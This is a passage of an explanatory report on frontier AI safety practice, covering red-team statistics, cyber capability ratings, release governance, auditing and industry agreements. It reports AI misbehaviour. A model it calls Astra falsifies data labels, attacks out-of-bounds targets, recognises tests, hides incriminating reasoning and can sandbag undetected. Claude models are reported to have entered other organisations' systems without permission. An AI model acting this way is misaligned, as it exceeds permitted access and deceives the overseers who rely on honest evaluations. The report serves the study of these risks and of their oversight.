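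Even careful testers will miss something, so a company should act when a model's score is still somewhat below the threshold. In the invented hacking test from the previous section, any model scoring above 30% needed safeguards. Suppose a new model solves 48 of 200 tasks, or 24%. Because 200 tasks are only a sample, its true score could be as high as 29% (24% plus 1.645 standard errors of 3 percentage points each). If earlier models gained five points after release as users found better prompts and tools, the company should plan for 34% and add the safeguards.

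Some developers write down their questions, methods and scoring rules before they start, which makes it harder to change the criteria after a disappointing result. The Forum warns that this can be too rigid, because testers often discover flaws in a test only while running it. A reasonable compromise is to allow changes but record each one, with the reason and whether the team had already seen results. The record should also include the exact version of the model, its tools and token budget, the number of attempts, and how the team treated refusals. Developers sometimes misconfigure tests, which is why OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark 19 days after release.

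Test results also go out of date. AISI measures models' hacking ability by the longest tasks they can complete with 80% reliability, where length is the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the faster rate, the length grows almost sixfold in a year (2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9). That figure compares successive models, but an existing model can also become more capable when somebody builds better tools for it. A framework should therefore give each result an expiry date and require a new test sooner if the company trains the model further or outsiders find a better way to use it.

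### How many failed attempts are enough

Suppose testers attack a safeguard n times and never get through. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of succeeding, the probability of no successes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%. If the true rate were any higher, the testers would have had more than a 95% chance of at least one success. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

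Thirty failed attempts are consistent with a true success rate as high as about 10%. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 failed attempts, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. If one of 300 attempts succeeds, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%, and the testers would need roughly 475 attempts in total, with no second success, to bring it back to 1%.

Small tests can miss rare behaviour. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. If Apollo had stopped after 100 runs, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification (0.9983¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.84).

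The formula gives too low an upper bound if the attempts resemble one another. Suppose 300 attempts consist of thirty ideas, each tried in ten slightly different wordings. If all ten wordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the testers have made only thirty independent attempts, and the upper bound is 10% rather than 1%. Attempts can also share a fault, such as a broken tool that makes them all fail.

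Real attackers don't choose their methods at random. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on many requests will use it again and may publish it. A safeguard that stopped more than 99% of the testers' attempts could then fail almost every time.

Running the same test more times doesn't solve this. OpenAI planted tempting but off-limits targets in some very difficult hacking tasks, and Astra never attacked them. OpenAI cautions that the test covered only two such targets, so the result is limited evidence about anything else. More runs would provide better evidence about those two targets but very little about others.

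### Attacking the safeguards

The Forum left safeguard testing out of its April 2025 report, then covered mitigations in June 2025 and advanced cyber risks in February 2026. The safeguards in Astra's release, for example, come in layers: refusal training, classifiers that block dangerous answers, action against suspicious accounts, and restricted access to the most sensitive abilities. Testers need to attack each layer separately to learn what happens if one fails, and all the layers together because an attacker will face them all.

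OpenAI tested the model's own refusals with a set of jailbreaks aimed at getting help with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who can keep trying needs only one attempt to work, so OpenAI also ran tests in which an automated attacker adapts to the model's answers, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt.

OpenAI then had testers attack the combined system, giving them access to the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. They found new jailbreaks that got the system to help develop attacks, and OpenAI added protections against them. Rerunning old jailbreaks after a fix is useful, but it can't show how many others remain.

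Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked the safeguards, and were told more than ordinary users are about which layer had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. The worked example in the previous section required safeguards that stop all but 2.5% of determined groups. By the 3/n rule, showing this directly would take about 120 independent groups, all failing. Four failures only put an upper bound of 53% on the share of groups that could succeed (using the exact formula, since the 3/n rule is poor for such small numbers). The four are better evidence than that suggests, because they were experienced and had unusual access, but the case for these safeguards has to rest mostly on the testers' skill rather than their number.

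Outside testers may also get quite different results from the developer. In OpenAI's evaluation of severe biological requests, the model alone responded safely 99.8% of the time. When SecureBio tested a version with safeguards on, it refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. These figures don't contradict each other, because the two evaluations used different questions and scoring, and an answer that isn't a refusal may still be fairly harmless. But a claim that safeguards stop 99% of requests means little without the list of requests. SecureBio also measured the share of harmless requests that got through, which fell from 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 95.3% for Astra. A framework should track this number too, because a model that refuses everything would pass any test of refusals.

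### The GPT-6 Astra rating

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level.

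A Critical model needs safeguards even during development, and OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified them. OpenAI paused only some of its work. It introduced isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access, stronger protection for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and monitoring of all Astra's work as an agent, and it paused the internal activities that did not yet meet the new requirements. It also held back some larger training runs while it settled stricter standards for them, and restarted the biggest on 28 August. OpenAI declared Astra Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later, at first to a limited set of organisations. It is debatable whether this kept the promise to halt, since some development continued while OpenAI was still working out the standard.

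Most of the evidence strongly supported the rating. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a browser and an operating system to attack. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra found unknown flaws in both and built working attacks. It first defeated the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then noticed that their copy lacked some of its normal protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to defeat the official version. Irregular, an outside security lab, also found a sharp rise in ability, with Astra solving 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware where GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34. However, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

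AISI published a further test on 1 December, too late to affect the release but useful for checking the rating. AISI's Zero Energy range simulates a company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, broke into it in all 12 runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs and that an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

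The model's 12 successes in 12 runs are enough to demonstrate a danger, although 12 failures would have been far too few to rule one out. If the runs were independent, the success rate on this network is above 78% with 95% confidence. The network was easier than a real one, though, because no security team was watching and a setup error gave the model a head start.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents the results as a sign of how fast hacking ability has advanced since April. The results are relevant mainly to the second condition in OpenAI's rating, since the models found a way through a well-protected network without human help. It is less clear whether the network counts as "hardened", because OpenAI and Irregular seem to define the term differently. The rating still looks right, because meeting either condition is enough and a false alarm would have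 done much less harm than a missed danger.

AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so its result supports the capability rating but can't show whether OpenAI's protections were good enough for release. AISI had expected the test to remain unbeaten "for a lot longer", as quoted in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). A model had first completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April.

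### Models that recognise a test

All of these methods rely on the assumption that a model behaves in a test as it would in use, which is becoming harder to believe. At a high reasoning setting, Apollo found signs in Astra's written reasoning that it suspected a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At Astra's maximum setting, the figure was 50.6%. Apollo saw little misbehaviour, but concluded that this was not substantial evidence either way because Astra recognised tests so often and Apollo had so little time.

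OpenAI tried to make its tests more realistic by replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, with simulated tools. Astra showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes it less likely that Astra behaved well only because it suspected a test.

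But it catches only the suspicions a model writes down. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there.

A model that recognizes it is being tested can also look more dangerous than it is. Before Astra's release, AISI gave it difficult hacking tasks in a simulated setting where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often considered that the whole setting might be fake. If it attacked only because it had correctly worked out that nobody could get hurt, the test exaggerates the danger. AISI could not yet tell whether that was the reason. Worryingly, models from other developers have wrongly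 described parts of a real environment as simulated before going out of bounds.

For a safety framework, this matters most when a result is reassuring. A model that breaks into a network has shown that it can, whatever it believed about the test, but a low score might come from a model that was deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. In April 2025, the Frontier Model Forum did not yet consider unprompted sandbagging a significant risk. By September 2026, OpenAI had found that Astra could sandbag undetected when told to. That isn't evidence that Astra does so unprompted, but OpenAI relied on below-threshold scores to place Astra under its High level for AI research and its Critical level for biology, and its monitors might have missed any sandbagging.

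Developers can reduce the problem by building tests from real use, training a model on similar tasks first so that it performs at its best, and checking test results against its behaviour after release. They could also treat recognition like contamination, as OpenAI suggests, and discount the affected results. A framework could require the company to publish the recognition rate beside every reassuring result, and set a rate above which the result no longer counts towards release.

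## Deciding who can stop a release and who audits the decision

After the tests, somebody has to decide whether the results are good enough to release the model. The people who understand the model best have usually spent months working towards its release, and even honest people in that position tend to read an ambiguous result as a pass. Banks and other high-risk businesses deal with this by dividing such decisions among people with different managers and incentives.

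### Separating the roles

The British bank Barings collapsed in 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, lost more than £800 million. Leeson also ran the office that recorded and settled his trades, so he could hide the losses until they were larger than the bank could cover. Banks now usually separate such jobs into "three lines of defence": the teams that take risks, a risk function that challenges them, and internal auditors who check both. A board oversees all three, and an outside auditor checks the company.

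In an AI company, the roles might look like this:

| Role | Job before a release | Reports to |
|---|---|---|
| Product and research teams | Build the model, test it and run its safeguards | The chief executive |
| Risk function | Challenges the results and sets conditions for release | The chief executive, with direct access to the board |
| Internal audit | Checks that everyone followed the procedures | A committee of the board |
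| Board | Decides how much risk to accept and settles disputes | Shareholders |
| Outside auditor | Checks whether the company's controls work | Whoever hires it, ideally the board |

The product and research teams "own" (are responsible for) the risk because their decisions create it. Internal audit is separate from the risk function because the risk function takes part in the release decision and so can't judge it neutrally afterwards.

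In its guidance on internal controls, Deloitte recommends separating the people who review a control from the "control owners" who carry it out. Deloitte considers a control effective if it both works as designed and reduces the risk it was meant to address. A classifier might work as designed, blocking every request on its designers' list of dangerous topics, but still let attackers through because the list is a year old.

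Separating risk-taking teams from risk-checking teams leads them to repeat one another's work. ProSight's *Testing and Monitoring Industry Survey 2025* (2025) found that financial institutions could still improve how these teams work together, including by removing such duplication. AI companies face a further problem because few people understand frontier models well enough to challenge the researchers who build them. A risk team that has to ask those researchers what a test result means can't check their work very effectively.

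Objections also need to reach the people who make the final decision. On the night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers at the company that made its boosters advised against launching in such cold weather, but their managers overruled them. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, found that the NASA officials who made the final decision did not know about the engineers' objections.

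OpenAI may have had a milder version of this problem. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball cites a New York Times report that the company ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in. According to company emails seen by the newspaper, executives pushed for faster testing, which went ahead without appropriate security checks. But companies do sometimes stop a release, as OpenAI did on 28 September 2026 when it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

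### One release decision, step by step

The invented developer from the worked example on risk tolerance accepts at most a 0.1% chance per year that its model enables a $10 billion cyberattack. Its new model scores 60% on the hacking test, so the safeguards may let through no more than 2.5% of determined groups. The company wants to release the model on 1 March, and a customer has offered a $40 million contract that depends on that date.

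The product team hires 40 groups to attack the safeguards. None of them gets through, and the team recommends release.

The risk function disagrees. Zero breaches by 40 groups are consistent with a true success rate as high as 7.2%, nearly three times the limit. Lowering the upper bound to 2.5% would take about 120 groups, and recruiting the other 80 would take six weeks. The head of product replies that no team could have done better than zero breaches, and that a rival released a similar model last week. Both sides describe the evidence accurately but disagree about who should bear the consequences of not having more of it.

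The outcome depends on who can veto the release. If the head of risk can only give advice and the chief executive decides, the model will probably go out on time, and nobody outside the company will learn that anyone objected. The contract and the rival are immediate concerns for the chief executive, while a small chance of disaster won't appear in any quarter's results.

Suppose the head of risk can block a release, and only a committee of independent directors can lift the block, which it must do in writing. The model stays unreleased while people argue, and the head of product has to persuade directors whose bonuses don't depend on the launch.

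The committee asks internal audit to check the testing records. The auditors find that 12 of the 40 groups worked for the same contractor and shared their methods. If those 12 count as one, the company has 29 independent attempts, and the upper bound rises to 9.8%. The analysts had estimated the risk without safeguards at 4% a year, so a full release could carry a risk of 0.39% a year (4% × 9.8%), almost four times what the company accepts.

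The committee then considers releasing the model only to organisations that pass a background check. The analysts think at most 4 of the 20 groups likely to attempt an attack would get access this way. That lowers the risk without safeguards to 0.8% a year (4 × 1/500) and the risk with safeguards to at most 0.08%, which is within the tolerance. The committee approves the limited release for 1 March and postpones the full one until about 90 more independent groups have tried and failed. The customer passes its background check and gets the model on time.

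This decision depends heavily on the guess that background checks would keep out 16 of the 20 groups. The committee therefore records who made the estimate and sets a date to compare it with what the company learns about its actual users.

Some months later, the outside auditor reviews the file to check whether the groups attacked the same version of the model that customers received, whether every customer passed a check, and whether the directors read the risk function's own memo or a summary written by the product team. If the company had trained the model further after the tests, all of the calculations above would apply to a different model from the one customers received.

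A head of risk with a veto may still block too much if they are blamed for disasters but never for delays. More likely, they will hesitate to use the veto because the chief executive can fire them. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) addresses this by recommending that the board or its risk committee approve any dismissal of the chief risk officer, and that the bank disclose it publicly. AI companies could easily adopt the same rule.

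A committee is also too slow for emergencies. If a model starts attacking outside systems during an overnight test, whoever is on duty needs the authority to shut it down without asking anyone. The committee can decide later whether to restart it.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September 2026, six companies promised to set up a version of this structure. Their leaders and President Trump signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) lists the company signers as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk of xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

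Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the others agreed on the text, but their companies did not sign it, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea for the pledge to a conversation Zuckerberg had at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg circulated a draft, and Huang helped gather support for it.

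Each company promised four layers of controls and audits:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team.** The company empowers a team to ensure that the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" and that someone fixes any problems.
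3. **Outside assessment.** An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended.
4. **Board oversight.** An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices, and accepted that writing these steps into law might eventually make sense. The promise about hacking came after Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents during testing, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. According to Rugaber and colleagues, some of the other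 promises described what the companies already did or had agreed to do.

The fourth layer is probably the most useful, because managers can't quietly shelve an unwelcome finding if auditors report directly to independent directors. But none of the layers gives anybody the power to stop a release, so the hypothetical developer could have met all four with a head of risk who only gives advice. The second layer also gives one team the jobs of challenging decisions and auditing them, and the signers did not promise to keep that team separate from the people who run the controls.

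The accord's test of "operating as intended" is also weak, because the company decides what it intends. A company with modest aims could get a clean report even from an honest auditor. Deloitte's definition of an effective control also requires the control to reduce the risk.

The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Duball reports that when asked about models causing harm, Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with bad actors. None of these agencies has a role in checking whether a company has appointed an auditor.

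Experts disagreed about how much this matters. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balanced regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards a self-regulation standard, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

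### The deadlines agreed in December

The original accord had no dates. Trump then created a government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. In October the task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December it and the six companies agreed on a timetable (set out in Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

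| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee to check whether the company is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

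The companies will also draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of December, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). Semafor judged that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement" (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). That seems fair, since nobody could have said in September when a company was late, and journalists can ask each of the six who its auditor is from January.

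However, a company can meet the 31 December deadline by hiring an auditor that day, even if the auditor never finishes an audit. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out other gaps. The companies have no deadline for fully implementing the safeguards. They are supposed to monitor how models behave in "critical areas", but nobody has defined these. The White House said the companies "will aim" to take these measures, and there are still no clear penalties for missing a date.

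The order of the deadlines is also odd, because the auditors could arrive a month before the companies have minimum standards for them to check. The board committees might then meet to review compliance with standards only a few days old. And because the standards are "internal", each of the six companies could adopt a different set.

Faisal reports that the task force and the companies will now communicate through the Frontier Model Forum. This spares the government six separate conversations, but the Forum depends on its members for funding, and two of the signers, Nvidia and xAI, don't belong to it. Government officials may need another way to learn about problems that a company would prefer to keep quiet.

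A company that wanted to close the main gap could add a commitment like this invented one:

> Our external auditor will give the board's safety committee a written opinion by 30 June 2027 on whether our controls keep the risk from our released models within the limits in our framework. We will publish the auditor's conclusion, unedited, within 14 days. If the auditor cannot reach a conclusion, we will publish that fact and the auditor's reasons.

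### What makes outside scrutiny independent

A company that chooses and pays its own auditor is the auditor's customer. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested how much this matters for factories in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally hired their own environmental auditors, who regularly reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other teams repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. The auditors became much more truthful, and the factories then cut their pollution.

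The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment alone. An AI audit also involves far more judgement than measuring smoke. The experiment is still good evidence that the same kind of auditor reports differently when the customer can't switch to another auditor.

Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor. The simplest improvement would be for the independent board committee to hire the auditor, set the fee and decide on any dismissal, as American law has required for the financial auditors of listed companies since 2002. Companies could go further by paying into a shared fund that assigns auditors, perhaps from a list certified by an industry body. The few organisations that can test frontier models well all need developers' cooperation to test the next model, so even an unpaid evaluator may soften a report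 to keep its access. An agreement covering several future models would reduce that temptation.

Access matters at least as much. Outside evaluators already examine complex models, although Trump told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to get into them. It is harder to settle how much evaluators get to see and for how long. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, which was enough to find some problems but too little to support much reassurance. Unlike someone testing a model, someone auditing a company's controls needs incident logs, records of exceptions, drafts of the release decision, and private conversations with staff, because finished documents alone don't show whether the controls work in practice.

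Companies have legitimate reasons to limit auditors' access. Each additional person who can use a model without safeguards, or see how the safeguards work, increases the risk of a leak. Having auditors work in the company's offices on its computers solves part of this problem, but it makes them more dependent on the company's help.

The Frontier Model Forum's August 2025 report on third-party assessments treats them as a complement to a company's internal work. That suits an evaluator who brings skills the company lacks, such as SecureBio's knowledge of biological threats. It is less suitable for an auditor, who has to judge the quality of the internal work and shouldn't have to rely on the company to choose which parts to check.

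An auditor also needs to be able to publish conclusions that the company dislikes. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report is encouraging because METR publicly said that the company had plausibly already crossed its automated-research threshold. Readers could not have learned from the public report alone how close the company was. But this was one review by one organisation, and Evelyn Aswad raised questions about Anthropic's arrangements for outside scrutiny in *Just Security* in October 2026. A sensible contract would let the company remove dangerous details and trade secrets but not change the conclusion, and would let the auditor tell readers when a removal affects what they can judge.

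Finally, an auditor needs a standard to judge the company against. Financial auditors use accounting rules that the company didn't write. Frontier AI has no settled equivalent, so unless a law sets further requirements, an auditor can mostly check whether a company followed its own framework. If the framework's commitments are vague, even an auditor with full access and independence will struggle to find a breach.

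### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside evaluators also depend on employees, who know which tests went badly and which questions to ask. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how easily this relationship can break down.

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) covers both sides. OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

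The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three also wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right, and both could be partly true. Korbak could have been doing exactly what the job required while sharing something that company policy prohibited. Even if OpenAI was enforcing a genuine policy, it could have frightened other employees out of speaking frankly to evaluators. Whatever OpenAI intended, researchers who read about the case and aren't sure what they're allowed to share will probably say less next time.

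Companies can prevent much of this by agreeing on the rules before an evaluator arrives. A written protocol could name the staff who may speak to the evaluator without a manager present, list the few kinds of information they must hold back, such as model weights and customers' data, and give them someone to ask when they are unsure. Under the White House accord, the independent board committee is already supposed to hear from outside evaluators. It could also review any proposed dismissal connected with staff conversations with evaluators before the dismissal takes effect. OpenAI could then have pointed to a decision by people other than the managers whose work METR was examining, and the researchers could have given their side before losing their jobs.

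## Drafting a best-practice document that competitors can agree on

Every frontier developer needs rules for talking to outside evaluators, and an evaluator who works with several companies would prefer one shared set. A coalition can write one for all its members. But the members are competitors, so they tend to settle on wording that none of them objects to, and competition law limits what they can agree on.

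### From a question to a published text

Drafting starts with a question narrow enough for a group of engineers to answer, such as how soon after a release a developer should attack its own safeguards again. How to make AI safe is too broad a question for a useful best-practice document. The Frontier Model Forum sorts its questions into four workstreams: biology, cyberattacks, the security of AI systems, and safety frameworks.

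The next step is to find out what members already do. For biology, the Forum held bi-monthly meetings with experts from inside and outside its member companies, which informed three briefs between December 2024 and May 2025. It first covered the kinds of biological test that exist, then how much of the results to make public, and finally the threshold at which a model needs more attention. This order is sensible because companies can agree on vocabulary without giving anything up, and they need a shared understanding of what a test is before they can usefully debate a threshold.

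The drafters then have to separate what all members do from what some do. Suppose a coalition asks six companies how soon after a release they retest their safeguards. Five answer 30, 60, 90, 90 and 180 days, and the sixth retests only when it releases a new model. All six retest eventually, but if the document recommends only that, no company has to change what it does. The drafters would do better to report that four of the six retest within 90 days and recommend 90 days to everyone. The other two would then have to retest sooner or explain why they don't. The coalition's staff should collect the answers and circulate only the totals, since companies will be more candid if their rivals can't see who gave which answer.

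The Frontier Model Forum's technical reports deal with the same problem. When the Forum introduced the series, it saw growing agreement on the overall structure of safety frameworks but "significant variation" in how companies carry them out. The reports therefore aim to describe current practice and support later standards.

Most coalitions also consult outsiders before they settle the wording. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* describes drawing on members' staff and external experts, and publishing "following careful review". The rest of the Forum's internal procedure is not public, including who writes the first draft, whether one member can veto a sentence, and what happens to outsiders' comments. If a report lacks an obvious recommendation, readers can't tell whether nobody thought of it or a member blocked it. A coalition could fix this with little extra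 work by publishing each draft for a month, answering the comments in writing, and letting members record a dissent.

The Frontier Model Forum often publishes a short brief first and a fuller report later. Its brief on thresholds came out in February 2025 and its technical report on the same subject in June, but its August 2025 report on third-party assessments had no earlier brief of its own. Eight of the eighteen briefs on the Forum's publications list have "preliminary", "early" or "emerging" in their titles, while none of the five reports does.

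Revision is the weakest step. The list doesn't mark any paper as a revised edition, so readers of the July 2024 brief on early best practices for evaluations have to work out for themselves which parts still hold. A review date on the front page would help.

The Forum also sends comments to public bodies that write guidance and standards. In September 2025 it commented on an outline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for a standard on testing AI systems. The outline is part of a programme in which NIST prepares an early draft with public input and then passes it to a private standards body, whose members debate and vote on it. Wording that six companies agreed on in private may therefore go to a vote among people who did not help write it and can reject it.

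### What consensus does to the wording

The Forum's annual report describes its May 2025 brief on biological thresholds as highlighting "emerging industry consensus". The threshold is the point at which a model's abilities "may require further assessments and/or enhanced safeguards". This wording allows a company whose model reaches the threshold to run another test, add a safeguard, do both, or decide that the model requires neither. That flexibility is probably why six companies could accept the wording.

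The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) recommends, under "Emerging practices", that institutions invest in response capacity "commensurate with the volume and severity of incidents" they expect. This is good advice, but an institution that expects few incidents can follow it by doing very little.

An emerging practice is something that some companies have started doing and that the drafters think others should consider. A company that ignores it hasn't broken a rule. A requirement obliges a particular party to do a particular thing in stated circumstances, so that anyone who knows the facts can recognise a breach. Drafters can usually turn one into the other by supplying an actor, a trigger, an action, a deadline and a record. Here is an invented provision that lacks nearly all of them:

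> Developers should share information about significant safeguard failures with their peers in a timely manner, where appropriate.

And here it is with the gaps filled:

> When a member confirms that a jailbreak gets one of its released models to answer at least 5 of the 20 prompts in the shared biology set, its head of safeguards will send the method to the named contact at every other member within 72 hours. Each recipient will test the method on its own released models within ten working days and send the result to the secretariat. The secretariat will log the dates and publish the number of warnings and the number of missed deadlines every January.

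The head of safeguards now knows that they are responsible and when the time limit begins. Outsiders learn in January whether members are meeting the deadlines, but they are not told about any of the jailbreaks.

It would be hard to get six legal departments to approve this text. One company has nobody on call at weekends and asks for "promptly" instead of 72 hours. Another worries that the log could become evidence in a lawsuit, so the members remove it. A third doesn't use the biology set and wants to add "or an equivalent test". Each request is reasonable, but together they bring the text more or less back to the first version. When a company objects to a number, a good drafter proposes a different number. Five working days would solve the weekend problem, and an annex could list the tests that count as equivalent.

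Soft wording can make sense when the science is young, because if six companies adopt the same bad threshold, they all make the same mistake. British corporate governance has a useful compromise called "comply or explain", under which listed companies either follow each provision of a code or publish their reasons for doing something else. An AI coalition could recommend retesting within 90 days on those terms, and use the published reasons to help decide whether 90 days was the right limit.

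### Sharing what nobody can publish

Some of the most useful practical knowledge can't go in a public document. A list of working jailbreaks, for example, would help attackers at least as much as developers.

The March 2025 agreement among the Frontier Model Forum's members covers this kind of information. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it spent about a year working out with its members' experts and lawyers what they could share and what legal protection they needed. The Forum also tested information sharing with research that members were publishing anyway, notifying researchers at other companies about jailbreaks Anthropic had found and OpenAI's reports on misuse.

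The agreement restricts how companies may use what they learn. The May 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses, all tied to safety or security, including better threat detection, evaluations, safeguards and safety research. A company that hears how somebody broke into a rival's model can use that information to strengthen its own model, but not in a sales pitch.

Some of this will be difficult to police, and the brief doesn't mention a penalty for misuse. The most sensitive category is "capabilities of concern". If a company warns that its new model is much better at designing biological agents, its rivals also learn something about its research, and their engineers can't forget it when planning their next model. A warning should therefore describe the danger and any known defence, but leave out release dates, training methods and customers.

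Members have also used the agreement to develop guidance and test sets for prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses in biology and cybersecurity, according to the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update. The Forum wants to give more of the industry access to tools that are too sensitive to publish. Secrecy makes sense here, but it means critics won't be able to read part of the industry's best practice. A government body with security clearance could at least review it.

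The May 2026 brief warns against confusing three activities:

- **Information sharing** is voluntary and continuous. A developer finds a new jailbreak that nobody has exploited yet, and tells its rivals.
- **Incident reporting** goes to an authority after a defined event, usually because a law requires it. An attacker has used the jailbreak and caused serious harm.
- **Incident response** is the work of containing the damage, for example by closing the attacker's accounts and blocking the method.

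The brief argues that taking part in information sharing should not trigger a duty to report, because companies would share less if it did. Experience in aviation supports this. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system that lets American pilots report their own mistakes with some protection from penalties, and it receives many reports of near misses that pilots might otherwise keep to themselves.

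The Forum's other advice on reporting is more convenient for its members. The Forum wants narrow definitions of an incident, written with input from the companies that would have to report, and deadlines that allow for thorough analysis. Narrow definitions have a purpose, since a regulator that receives thousands of trivial reports may well miss the serious one. But a company shouldn't need to finish its analysis before telling anyone that something has gone wrong. The EU's cybersecurity rules for essential services seem a better model for AI than a single late deadline. Under those rules, companies give an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72, and a final report about a month later.

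### How the EU drafted its Code of Practice

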